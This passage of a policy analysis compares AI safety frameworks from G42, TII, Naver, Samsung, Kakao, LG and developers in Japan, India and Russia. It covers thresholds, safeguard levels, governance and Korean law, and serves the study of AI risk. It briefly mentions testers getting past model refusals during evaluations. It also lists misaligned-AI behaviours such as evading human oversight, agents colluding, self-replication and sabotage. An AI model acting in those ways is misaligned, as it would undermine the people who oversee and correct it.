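Testing has two stages. To find out how close a new Arabic model is to the biological threshold, for example, Inception would first run public and in-house benchmarks. If the model does worse on the public ones than another company's model that testers have found to be definitively below the threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is too. If not, testers study the model's biological capabilities in depth, using fine-tuning, careful prompting and software tools to get past refusals and avoid underestimating the model.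 They may also test a model made for Arabic or Hindi in that language.

This shortcut makes sense for a developer behind the frontier because it avoids expensive trials of models that are very unlikely to be dangerous. But it depends on other companies' results. As leading models cross the thresholds, the most capable model that is still clearly safe will be increasingly out of date, and G42 will be able to use the shortcut less often. For a model like K2 Think, tests of the original Qwen model would be a reasonable starting point, but further training can add dangerous abilities, as it did with GLM-5.3.

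### Two ladders of safeguards

A model that reaches a threshold needs stronger deployment safeguards to prevent misuse and stronger security to prevent theft of its weights. The safeguards and the security measures each have four levels.

| Level | What deployment safeguards must withstand | What security must withstand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing beyond ordinary misuse | Nothing special; open-source release is possible |
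| 2 | A determined user trying to get weapons advice or automate powerful cyberattacks | Theft by malicious individuals or organisations, including criminals and state-sponsored groups |
| 3 | Sophisticated attempts to jailbreak or misuse the model | Concerted, state-supported attempts to steal weights or key algorithmic secrets |
| 4 | Concerted attempts at misuse with state support | Concerted, state-supported attempts to steal weights |

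The requirements for security level 4, the highest, are almost the same as those for level 3. The framework does not yet define what would trigger either level. G42 has committed to defining a more advanced threshold, requiring level 3 for example, once a model reaches an existing one. The current biological and cyber thresholds therefore seem to require level 2.

Security level 2 requires that a malicious organisation be highly unlikely to obtain the model's weights, and a company can't meet that standard for weights it has published. As written, G42's rules therefore require it to keep any model that crosses either threshold closed. This is stricter than Moonshot's rule for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which depends on what rival models can already do. G42 does not state this requirement explicitly, and it would be tested only if a model G42 wanted to release openly crossed a threshold.

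If G42 can't reach the required deployment level, it must restrict the model's deployment. If it can't reach the required security level, it must pause further development of the model's capabilities. The Seoul commitment is stronger, because G42's "restrict" could mean a complete ban or only a shorter list of customers.

The deployment safeguards apply only to products that G42 releases externally. A model used only by G42's staff would be protected against theft but would not necessarily have safeguards against its own harmful behaviour. The framework also has no loss-of-control threshold, so it offers little guidance on a model that becomes dangerous inside the company.

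### Who decides, and who helped write it

At launch, G42's Frontier AI Governance Board consisted of its chief responsible AI officer, Andrew Jackson, its head of responsible AI, its head of technology risk and its general counsel. The board reviews the most capable models, investigates breaches and refers serious ones to G42's executive committee. The executive committee must approve any change to the framework.

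Jackson led the board that judged whether models were safe and was also the chief executive of Inception, which built both G42's language models and the software G42 uses to test for severe risks. The other three board members could balance this conflict of interest, but G42 has not explained how the board votes. American practice is not obviously better, since OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the company's final release decisions.

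G42 credits METR and SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management, with helping shape the framework's governance and risk mitigation strategies. It does not say which parts came from them.

METR and SaferAI, which both helped G42 with its framework, have since assessed it. METR included it in its nine-element comparison, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by SaferAI researchers, ranked it third of twelve. The paper discloses SaferAI's role and gives reasons for each score, so readers can check for favouritism. Still, most companies did not have this kind of help from their future assessors.

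### What G42 has delivered

Cabral, in *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches AI safety framework amid global concern over regulation risks*, reports a phased rollout of the framework, with basic security in the first six months and the operational rollout within twelve. Eight months after the launch, G42 reported on its progress in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025).

| Promise in February 2025 | What followed |
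|---|---|
| A governance board | A committee with a broader remit by October 2025 |
| Regular transparency reports | First report in October 2025, with no test results for any named model |
| Annual outside reviews | Still a plan in October 2025; no published review is known |
| Internal audits | No published findings are known |
| A public leaderboard for severe risks | Launched with the framework, but absent from the October report |
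| A more advanced threshold once a model reaches an existing one | No revised framework on G42's website by May 2026 |

In its October report, G42 calls the new body the Frontier AI Governance & Sensitive Use Case Committee. The committee assesses frontier models and other sensitive uses of AI. If it finds the risk of a proposed project too high and the developers cannot reduce it, the project does not go ahead. On paper this gives the committee a veto, though G42 does not name its members. G42 also makes its general responsible AI team responsible for approving projects, which makes the committee's authority less clear. A council above both had its terms of reference and was "ready to actively engage", which suggests it had not yet done much.

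Outside reviews are the most important thing missing, and G42 has described them in two ways. The framework describes an annual external review of whether its text is adequate, based on comparing G42's practices with industry standards. The launch statement and the October report describe a review of compliance. A reviewer could judge adequacy mostly from published documents. A compliance review would require access to test records and the committee's decisions, but only it could show whether G42 had used its thresholds at all.

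The transparency report does not answer that question. G42 had promised to share risk assessments, but the report highlights other kinds of tests. AraGen, G42's public ranking of Arabic models, scores answers for qualities such as correctness and helpfulness. MEDIC, from its health company M42, tests medical models for qualities such as clinical safety and bias. G42 says its tests with adversarial prompts about misinformation and security are still developing. The report mentions Jais only in a case study about a training programme for Emiratis, whose participants added 14 billion tokens, or small units of text, to the model's Arabic training data.

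G42 keeps a repository that records the risk assessments and tests of every model it develops, starting at the design stage. The repository is internal, so the public can't tell whether G42 has assessed Jais or K2 Think against its biological threshold.

In May 2026, G42's publication page still carried the framework and didn't mention a new version. If the company has kept its promise to add a harder threshold whenever a model reaches an existing one, none of its models had reached one by then. That is plausible, given how far they are from the frontier, but the evidence is weak because the page would look the same if nobody had run the tests.

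### TII and its Falcon models

When TII signed in Seoul, its chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, called the institute a "firm believer" in trusted and secure AI and said it was committed to making its models open-source, according to The National's *UAE developers join Google and Microsoft in global AI safety pledge* (2024). She did not explain how TII would reconcile open release with its new promise to withhold models that were too dangerous. TII could follow G42, which allows open release only for models below its thresholds.

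TII has licences and model cards instead of a framework. It released Falcon-40B under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that does not restrict harmful uses. Later Falcon models have come with TII's own licence, whose acceptable use policy forbids breaking the law, harming children and spreading false information to hurt others. In the Falcon-40B model card, TII warns that the model will repeat stereotypes common online and advises developers to assess the risks and add guardrails before using it in a product.

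These documents leave the safety work to whoever downloads the model, and a criminal can ignore them. They also don't address whether TII should publish the weights.

TII's models may be too weak to be dangerous, and TII could argue that they therefore need no framework, but G42 has already written a simple procedure for such models. TII could list the capabilities that worry it, compare each new Falcon model with stronger models that others have already tested, and publish the results. A short document committing TII to do this, and to withhold the weights of any model that failed the comparison, would fulfil much of what it promised in Seoul.

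### American chips and the conditions attached

The strongest outside pressure on G42 concerns its ties to China. Before Microsoft invested, G42 held shares in Chinese companies and used Huawei equipment, and American officials feared that advanced technology would leak to Beijing. G42 agreed to cut those ties. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The two companies signed a binding assurance agreement, developed with the US and UAE governments, on complying with trade, security and responsible AI rules. G42 signed the Seoul commitments the following month.

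In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. The UAE promised to invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, and to align its national security rules with those of the United States so that chips would not be diverted. G42 then launched Stargate UAE, the first large project on the campus, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and Cisco. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved the export to G42 of the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that the company meet strict security and reporting requirements.

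The American export conditions overlap with G42's security levels. Controls on who can enter a data centre, rent its computing power and copy its files make model weights harder to steal, whether the worry is Chinese espionage or a stolen model that can help make weapons. The American conditions are easier to enforce, because Washington can refuse the next export licence, while a breach of G42's framework carries no penalty.

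They have much less to do with the thresholds. G42 could meet all of the Commerce Department's conditions for a chip licence, such as knowing its customers, without ever running an uplift trial to find out what its own models could teach a novice about pathogens.

The Saudi case supports this reading. Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, develops the ALLaM Arabic models. It did not sign the Seoul commitments, and METR's list of published frameworks includes no Saudi developer. The Commerce Department still approved the same number of chips for Humain as for G42, on the same day and with similar conditions, so a frontier safety framework does not seem to have been required.

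## Naver, Samsung, Kakao and LG in South Korea

Naver runs South Korea's leading search portal and makes the HyperCLOVA X language models. It published its framework in June 2024, within four weeks of signing the Seoul commitments and well before the Paris deadline. The framework treats loss of control as one of two main risks, whereas G42's has no threshold for it. In July 2026 Naver released a second version, which no longer mentions loss of control.

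Samsung Electronics also signed in Seoul. Kakao and LG AI Research, the other two large Korean developers with published safety policies, did not.

### How Naver's 2024 framework worked

Naver (2024) divides AI risks into loss of control and misuse. It defines loss of control as AI systems causing "severe disempowerment of the human species". Misuse covers people who use AI to make biochemical weapons or use it in other ways that go against its purpose. Naver manages loss of control with a risk assessment scale and misuse with a risk assessment matrix.

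Naver sorts AI systems into three levels of technology that determine how often it reviews them. It schedules no reviews for the lowest level, which it calls hyperscale AI. Frontier AI, the middle level, is reviewed every three months, or sooner if performance has grown sixfold. Naver has not set a schedule for the top level because those systems do not exist yet. It estimates performance from the computing power used in training, since performance usually rises with size.

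Suppose Naver reviews a frontier model in January that took 10²⁵ calculations to train, and in February finishes a successor that took seven times as many. Naver reviews the successor immediately because it has passed the sixfold threshold. If the successor had taken only three times as many, its review could wait until April, and Naver might have launched the model by then.

Tracking computing power can also fail to detect dangerous gains, such as the jump in hacking ability between Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. That gain was just over threefold, too small to trigger an early review under Naver's rule even if Naver had measured it directly. The three-month review was therefore the more useful safeguard.

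The larger gap is that Naver promises to look for "signs of alarm" at a review but does not describe the tests or the results that would oblige it to act, which helps explain why METR found no capability thresholds in the framework. The review schedule also depends on Naver counting its own models as frontier AI, so if it placed HyperCLOVA X at the hyperscale level, it owed no reviews. Neither version of the framework includes the results of a review.

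The matrix for misuse is more specific about what Naver will do.

| | Low need for guardrails | High need for guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| **General-purpose system** | Deploy and monitor | Withhold until additional safety measures are in place |
| **Special-purpose system** | Open only to authorised users | Do not deploy |

When it announced the framework, Naver gave the example of an AI system for developing biochemical materials, which it would open only to users with specific qualifications. If Naver's teams concluded that even this system needed strong guardrails, the system would move to the bottom right of the matrix and Naver would not deploy it. A general chatbot with the same knowledge of chemistry would fall in the top right, so Naver would have to block its dangerous abilities and show that the safeguards worked before releasing it.

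"Do not deploy" may not be final, since according to the announcement, Naver withholds systems that need extensive safety measures, whatever their purpose, until it has reduced the risk. The matrix covers only deployment, whereas the Seoul promise also covers development. Naver gives no test for distinguishing a low need for guardrails from a high one. Staff from different teams jointly estimate the probability of harm, a working group chooses which issues to raise, and the board makes the final decision. Even so, Naver had written down a condition under which it would keep a model from the public.

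### Version 2.0 and the move to services

Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) contains no quarterly reviews, sixfold trigger or scale for loss of control. Naver now calls the 2024 text a beta version but still hosts it. The hosted copy names the AI Safety Center as its manager, and Naver set up the center only in March 2026, so it has reissued the old document since then. Nothing in the new framework indicates that the old reviews continue.

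| | June 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **What Naver assesses** | Mainly models | Services, which may combine several models |
| **Risks** | Loss of control and misuse | Threats to life, economic loss and unjust discrimination |
| **Timing** | Frontier models every three months, or after a sixfold gain | Before and after launch, depending on the service |
| **Strictest stated response** | Do not deploy | Impact assessment before launch, then continued evaluation |
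| **Final decision** | Board | Board |

The new risk taxonomy pairs each of three values with each of three groups that Naver wants to protect. The values are life and physical safety, economic value, and freedom from unjust discrimination. The groups are users, the wider public and the "AI service ecosystem".

For example, Naver's staff would use the taxonomy to ask whether a shopping agent that acts for a customer could lose the customer money or treat some customers unfairly. They would then place the service in the AI impact assessment matrix, which separates high-risk areas, called special domains, from general ones. Shopping would probably be a general domain with broad use. Naver classes such a service as a "notable" risk and requires suitable safety measures before launch. A service in a special domain with a high potential impact would also need an impact assessment before launch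 and further evaluations afterwards.

The safety evaluation checks whether the service works as intended and whether it produces harmful or inaccurate output. Naver then decides whether the service meets its unpublished safety standards. Naver uses user feedback and its experience running the service in later evaluations.

A consultation process called CHEC 2.0 connects these steps. It grew out of an ethics consultation that Naver introduced in 2022. Through it, each service team works with the AI Safety Center from planning until after launch. Naver has applied the process to AI Tab, a new service. The center and a risk management working group sit above the service teams and under the chief corporate responsibility officer. The board's risk management committee has the final say.

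### Does the new version weaken the framework?

Naver gives three reasons for the change. First, it is building AI into its existing services, and the same model can pose different risks in each. Second, those services increasingly combine models from inside and outside the company, so reviewing one model can miss problems that come from the combination. Third, South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force in January 2026. Song Dae-seop, who leads Naver's safety policy, said the task had grown from making a single model safe to designing services for tens of millions of people (Lee, 2026, *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services*).

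These are good reasons for a company in Naver's position, which cannot control how another developer trains a model but can control where it uses that model and what it lets the model do. The quarterly reviews had so little content that dropping them may have made little difference. The new version also gives a specialist office a role in every service, which should make Naver more likely to catch ordinary harms, such as an agent that spends a customer's money badly.

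Naver's 2026 framework is weaker on severe risks than the 2024 version. If Naver found that a general assistant could help a novice grow a dangerous pathogen, the 2024 matrix would have required it to withhold the assistant until additional safety measures were in place. The 2026 matrix requires suitable safety measures in advance but states no duty to withhold the assistant. Naver could still decide that the assistant fails its internal standards, but outsiders would not know what those standards require. The new version also does not mention biochemical weapons, although Naver says it builds on the misuse risks in the old one.

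The timing is also awkward because Naver dropped loss of control while introducing agents, which it describes in the new version as systems that reason and act autonomously within limits set by users. It promises to examine new risks as they arise.

Version 2.0 is probably a better guide to running Naver's consumer products, but it is a worse frontier safety framework. Neither version has capability thresholds, and the current one drops the 2024 text's clear condition for withholding a model. METR's December 2025 list, which counts Naver as having published a framework, predates the change.

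### Samsung's framework for devices

Samsung's *AI Safety Framework* is a five-page document about AI that runs on phones, appliances and other consumer electronics. It covers how Samsung checks training data, documents its models and tests them for safety.

Samsung's testers plan an evaluation around the threats they expect, choose benchmarks and comparison models, and attack the model in an isolated environment. They then report the weaknesses to the developers, who may retrain the model or choose a safer one, and test again. The benchmarks cover toxicity, bias, truthfulness and reliability. Samsung's policy page, *AI Ethics*, also lists leaks of personal information and "dangerous information" among the risks the company evaluates, but does not define dangerous information.

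Neither document sets a threshold for severe risk or a condition for halting development or release. Samsung could reasonably argue that the Seoul duties do not apply to its devices, because a small model on a phone is not a frontier model, but it does not do so in either document.

Samsung's ethics page, updated in June 2026, presents the framework as fulfilling the company's commitments under the "Seoul AI Business Pledge". Companies signed that separate, easier pledge on the second day of the Seoul summit. They agreed to work more closely with AI safety institutes and to help people identify AI-generated content, according to Asia Business Daily's *Commitment to Responsible AI Development*. The duty to publish a framework by the Paris summit came from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the page does not mention. Samsung may have confused the two, but a reader of its page would not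 learn that it had promised to set thresholds for severe risks.

### Kakao and LG AI Research

Kakao and LG AI Research signed the business pledge but not the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, so they never promised to publish thresholds.

Kakao, which runs South Korea's dominant messaging app, announced its AI Safety Initiative in October 2024. The initiative combines ethical principles, a cycle of identifying, assessing and responding to risks, and three levels of oversight. Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Establishes AI Risk Management System* (2024) lists the levels, from first to third, as Kakao's AI safety organisation, a company-wide risk committee and the highest decision-making body.

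In *AI ethical principles and AI risk management framework*, Kakao divides risks into technical ones, caused by an AI system, and ethical ones, caused by a person. A chatbot that invents medical facts would pose a technical risk, and a user who asks it to write a scam would pose an ethical one. The distinction helps staff choose a remedy, but it does not separate minor harms from catastrophic ones. Kakao describes no capability thresholds and no result that would stop a release.

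In May 2025 Kakao released three open-source models that detect different kinds of harmful content, which other developers can add to their own services. MLex reported that South Korea's science ministry has also tested a Kakao model, which scored higher than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3 on several safety benchmarks. Those are modest competitors, but the test shows that the government can evaluate Korean models with its own tools.

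LG AI Research, which makes the EXAONE models, has the most detailed risk list of the four companies. LG AI Research's *LG Accountability Report on AI Ethics 2025* (2026) divides 226 risks into four domains:

- **Universal human values (55 risks):** violence, self-harm and violations of privacy
- **Social safety (75):** misinformation and help with crime
- **Korean sensitivity (60):** disputed history, relations with North Korea and other local subjects
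- **Future risk (36):** loss of control, collusion between AI agents, evasion of human oversight and self-replication

LG wrote five criteria for each risk and judges an answer inappropriate if it violates any of them. LG staff and outside specialists attack the models in six languages, sometimes by gradually leading a conversation towards a harmful request. LG then uses the weaknesses they find to train the models to refuse or respond safely.

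LG also built a benchmark of 2,260 questions, ten for each risk. Its K-EXAONE model gave acceptable answers to 96.1 per cent of them, compared with 92.5 per cent for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 73.0 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2. LG calls this independent validation, but it wrote the risk list and the questions, and it trained its model on weaknesses found with the same list. The result is better evidence that LG met its own goals than that K-EXAONE is safer than its rivals.

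The benchmark also assesses loss of control by a model's answers. Ten questions about self-replication can show whether K-EXAONE gives acceptable answers, but not whether it could copy itself to another computer. Shanghai AI Laboratory's self-replication tests instead examine what an agent does.

LG reviews its projects as well as its models. In 2025 it assessed about 60 projects and found 219 potential risks, 60 per cent of them related to data, such as unrepresentative samples and copyright. Staff give each planned remedy a priority, an owner and a deadline. When LG checked, it had carried out 82 per cent of the remedies, and it attributed most of the rest to postponed or continuing projects. LG does not say which risks would stop a project or what minimum benchmark score a model needs for release.

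That omission matters more for LG than for Kakao or Samsung because LG has since released the weights of K-EXAONE 2.0. LG AI Research published the model on 31 July 2026 under a licence that allows unrestricted commercial use. With 750 billion parameters, it is the largest model any Korean developer has built. It averaged 94.6 on two safety benchmarks, one of them LG's own, but that score applies only to the model as LG released it.

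### The AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act promotes the AI industry and regulates the labelling of AI-generated content, the safety of the most powerful models, and AI in sensitive fields such as energy and transport.

윤's *불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'…韓 'AI기본법' 다시 보니* (2026) explains that the safety duties for the most powerful models apply only to systems that meet three criteria. The system's training must have used at least 10²⁶ calculations in total, and the system must use the most advanced technology and threaten serious harm to fundamental rights. Its operator must then identify, assess and reduce risks, and monitor the system continuously. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) adds that operators may have to report the results to the science ministry.

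The computing threshold is much easier to check than a capability threshold, because a developer can add up the calculations without judging what the model can do. But it has the same weakness as Naver's sixfold rule. 윤 compares the Act with a proposal that Anthropic's Dario Amodei made in September 2026 for outside evaluation whenever AI reaches certain levels of ability. Both add safety duties as AI becomes more powerful, but Amodei's checkpoints would depend on what models can do, while the Korean duties begin at a single threshold based mainly on computing power.

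When the Act took effect, the government believed that no model in South Korea or abroad met all the criteria (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). No Korean model is known to have met them since. The most likely candidate is K-EXAONE 2.0, but LG has not published how much computing power it used.

The model appears to fall short of the threshold, based on a rough calculation. Training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token, so a model that used all 750 billion parameters for every token would reach the threshold after about 22 trillion tokens. The first K-EXAONE used a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the parameters are used for each token. If the new model does too, it would need several times more tokens.

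The Act also covers foreign systems that affect Korean users, so an American developer could be the first to face these duties. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, large foreign providers without a Korean office may have to appoint a local representative, for example if they average a million Korean users a day.

Enforcement has barely begun. The ministry promised a grace period of at least a year, during which it would generally not investigate or fine companies except in cases such as loss of life or human rights violations. Ordinary enforcement cannot start before late January 2027, and the government can extend the grace period. Even then, companies would normally be fined only after ignoring an order to correct a problem, and the maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, an analysis for the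 Stimson Center, argues that this is too small to matter to most medium-sized or large companies. She recommends larger penalties and a phased timetable instead of another extension.

Amendments that took effect in July 2026 covered other subjects, including public purchasing of AI and support for vulnerable users, according to 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…'세계 두 번째' 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026).

The strictest part of Naver's new framework requires a full impact assessment before launch for services in special domains, which Naver defines as the areas where people use "high-impact AI" as the Act defines it. In January 2026 the government said that no service in South Korea yet fell into that category. If Naver reads the definition as narrowly as the government does, none of its current services would need the assessment.

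## Developers in Japan, India and Russia

No company from Japan, India or Russia signed the Seoul commitments, and none is among the twelve developers whose frameworks METR compared. But companies in all three countries train large language models. Japanese developers report on their safety practices under a G7 scheme, Indian developers made two pledges at a summit in New Delhi, and Russia's leading developers signed an ethics code. None of these arrangements requires a company to withhold a model because of its capabilities.

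### Japan's Hiroshima reports

The G7 countries began the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Japan in May 2023, and that December they adopted a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The severe risks the process covers overlap with those in METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers behind the frontier.

The reporting framework followed in February 2025. A company answers 39 questions about how it manages risk, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, publishes the answers. *Launch of the "Reporting Framework" for the International Code of Conduct* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists seven Japanese companies that agreed to take part at the start: Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank. All seven had filed by 23 April, and Hitachi and ABEJA followed in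 November. Japan supplied nine of the first 24 reports, more than any other country.

At least three of these companies make their own language models. NTT (2026) describes its tsuzumi 2 as a compact model that runs on a single graphics chip and handles Japanese business documents well. Preferred Networks makes the PLaMo models. SoftBank's subsidiary SB Intuitions makes Sarashina, which it says helped expand the database behind a government portal for businesses (*"Sarashina" Utilized to Support Database Expansion for "G-Biz Portal"*, 2026).

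According to NTT's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), staff put every AI project through a common checklist and place it in one of three risk levels: prohibited, high or limited. The definitions come from the European Union's AI Act and Japan's business guidelines, and the level depends on what the system is for. A tsuzumi model that summarises contracts for a bank would probably count as limited risk, even if it could help a novice grow a dangerous pathogen.

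NTT also seeks outside red-teaming for language models that the general public uses, which might uncover the problem. But it does not name the testers, list the dangers they look for or describe a result that would stop a release. When it explains how tests lead to action, the only risk it names is hallucination, and its remedies include warning users. The report contains no capability thresholds and no test results for any model.

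Asked in the questionnaire how it protects model weights, NTT replied that its systems use existing foundation models, which it does not train further. But elsewhere in the same report it describes its research on building lightweight Japanese models. It seems to have answered the first question as a company that uses AI and the second as one that develops it. Many respondents had trouble deciding which role to answer in. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) found that eight of the first 24 organisations wrote mainly as developers, six mainly as users of AI in their products, and the rest took mixed or other approaches.

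SoftBank's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes four risk levels, which depend partly on a service's user numbers and revenue. Both are poor measures of severe risk, though they are sensible for judging how far an ordinary fault would spread. SoftBank holds executive reviews of high-risk projects and does not release commercial services that fail its quality checks. Its red-teamers look for harmful answers, bias and privacy violations.

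Preferred Networks' *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is the most candid of the three. The company was only "considering" red-teaming its language models, and it discloses test results only when a contract requires it.

According to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page, the OECD does not review or verify the reports before publishing them. One of the two South Korean organisations on the list is a preparatory school, while Naver, Samsung, Kakao and LG are all absent, so a place on the list is little evidence that a company has a safe model. Bogen and colleagues recommend stronger verification. Companies may resist it, since the mostly Japanese participants interviewed by University of Tokyo researchers objected to a proposal to score the reports.

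The OECD published the *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, the new version of its questionnaire, on 28 May 2026. The first question includes a box for companies that have thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The next question asks how they decide when a severe risk is unreasonable, and cites the Seoul commitments as one model. A company without formal thresholds can describe its ordinary decision-making instead, so the new version makes it easier to see which companies lack thresholds but does not require them to adopt any.

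At the launch, 57 organisations had promised to use the new version, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2026). The OECD had published 35 reports for 2026 by 19 November, eight of them from Japan. NTT had filed again, but SoftBank and Preferred Networks had not, so their latest answers were from 2025.

### India's two pledges

Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, launched two language models, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. It also signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments there, as did the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Cohere as the foreign signatories.

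Rediff's *AI Impact Commitments in New Delhi* quotes the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, on the companies' pledges. The first is to advance understanding of "real-world AI usage through anonymised and aggregated insights", to help governments make policy on jobs and skills. The second is to strengthen "multilingual and contextual evaluations", so that AI works well across languages and cultures, especially in poorer countries. The companies are to publish their findings on usage by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027.

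The first commitment concerns economic statistics and the second mostly concerns quality. Neither mentions weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A section heading in Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) calls them "a pair of safety commitments", which overstates their focus on safety. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) traces how the summits' focus moved from existential risks at Bletchley Park in 2023 to the practical effects of AI at New Delhi.

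The second pledge could still help with severe risks. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Hindi or Tamil, and a developer that already tests in those languages could check for this with little extra work. G42's framework provides for such testing. Under the New Delhi wording, the company decides whether to do it and promises only to test "a subset of languages and cultural contexts". Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, welcome the pledge's clarity but note that it is not binding.

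Signatories are expected to report progress through channels such as the Hiroshima framework, but none of the four Indian developers had reported there by mid-November. The only Indian company listed there is Infosys, an IT services firm that did not sign the pledges.

India's government has its own guidelines, based on seven principles that Press Information Bureau (2026) calls "guiding sutras". The guidelines are voluntary and general, covering the whole economy, so they cannot replace a company's plan for testing its own models.

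The government has more leverage through its supply of computing power. It has brought more than 38,000 graphics processors into a subsidised national facility, and at the summit it previewed plans to buy another 20,000. It could require developers to test for dangerous capabilities before using these chips to train their largest models, much as the US government attaches security conditions to chip exports. Neither the commitments nor the principles include such a condition.

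### Russia's ethics code

Russia's main developers of language models are Sber, a majority state-owned bank, and Yandex, which runs the country's leading search engine. Both were among the first signatories of the AI Ethics Code, which Russia's AI Alliance, an industry group, launched with government support in October 2021. The code is voluntary and covers only civilian AI. Most of it concerns common AI ethics issues such as discrimination, privacy and telling people when they are dealing with a machine.

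It also has a clause on recursive self-improvement, which is striking for a company pledge written more than two years before the Seoul summit. The clause encourages signatories to cooperate in identifying ways to create "strong" AI (systems with broad, human-like abilities) and in preventing the threats it could bring. It places the use of strong AI under state control.

Under the Seoul commitments, companies set their own thresholds, but the Russian code has none. It does not specify a test for recognising strong AI or the point at which a developer should call in the state. The state is also Sber's controlling shareholder, so it might gain from a powerful model while it would also decide how people may use it.

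In March 2024 Sber, Yandex and other members of the alliance signed a declaration on generative AI. It covers concerns that companies face when running a public chatbot: transparency, respect for sources, misuse and disinformation, and user education. It does not commit the signatories to testing whether their models could help with weapons or escape human control.

The Hiroshima framework does not provide outside scrutiny of Russian developers either. Only organisations from countries that belong to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adhere to the OECD's AI principles, may file reports, and Russia meets none of these conditions.

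### Does a developer behind the frontier need a framework?

Many of these companies could reply that they don't need a frontier safety framework because the Seoul text covers only frontier models, which they don't build. If a weaker model adds nothing to what criminals can already get elsewhere, testing it for weapons risks wastes a small team's time. For example, a company that makes a compact model for reading Japanese invoices would have little reason to prioritize an uplift trial.

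METR accepts much of this argument. Under its template, a developer can skip the expensive work if its models score below chosen limits on tests of general ability, score below separate limits on tests related to specific dangers, and have had no special training on chemical or biological data. The template leaves the limits blank but supplies reference scores, mostly from models released in 2024.

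| What the developer checks | Example test | Reference scores |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | MATH (mathematics problems) | GPT-4o 76.6% |
| Biological weapons | ProtocolQA (questions on laboratory protocols) | Human experts 79%, o1-preview 73.1%, GPT-4o 57.4% |
| Cyberattacks | eyeballvul (finding flaws in code) | Claude 3 Opus 14.1% |
| Automated AI research | LiveCodeBench (programming) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 48.8% |

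Suppose an Indian developer sets its ProtocolQA limit at 45 per cent, well below GPT-4o's score. If its next model scores 40, it publishes the result and continues development, provided the other conditions hold. If the model scores 50, the stricter half of the template applies. The developer must then test whether the model could help a novice, for example with an uplift trial built on harmless tasks. If it cannot rule this out, it needs better safeguards before release and enough security to keep most criminals from stealing the weights. If it can't put the required measures in place, it must halt frontier development and deployment.

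A developer behind the frontier may still have a dangerous model, because the difficulty of making a pathogen stays the same as the frontier advances. Chinese models that trail today's leaders are far ahead of anything available in early 2024, so they would fail METR's conditions. Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model might fail too, since a single score above a limit is enough and The Asia Group describes the model as supporting complex reasoning. Failing would mean only that a developer could no longer answer safety concerns just by saying it is behind the frontier, not that its model was dangerous.

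A company that cannot afford to train a frontier model can still have a strong one by downloading and adapting Kimi K3.1 Pro. If it fine-tunes the model on invoices, it can reasonably argue that it has added no danger, because the original weights are already public. That argument is not reasonable for a model fine-tuned on biological data, which is why the third condition is useful.

The template's reference scores are old enough that many modest models may now exceed them, and a company whose every release exceeds the limits will be tempted to raise them. Raising them to match the latest models would bring back risk creep. A better basis for the limits would be the strongest model that outside testers have shown to be harmless, which is close to the shortcut G42 uses.

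The benchmarks cost little to run, but the template also calls for a responsible committee and a consultation with an outside auditor every three to six months, which is a lot for a start-up with no dangerous models. But METR presents the template as an example to adapt, and a small developer could begin with the benchmark limits, a named person responsible for the tests and a promise to publish the scores. NTT, SoftBank and Preferred Networks already have the staff and procedures to do this.

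## How the documents compare with US frameworks

Critics usually judge the Chinese, Emirati and Korean documents against the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. That comparison is harder than it was a year ago because Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, OpenAI began rewriting its own in August, and both have since announced reaching thresholds that used to be hypothetical.

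### The American frameworks in December 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, now separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It has thresholds for four dangers: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, sabotage by misaligned AI systems that people rely on heavily, and automated research. The recommendations for the industry are stricter, and Anthropic uses them as a guide but does not promise to follow them if its rivals don't.

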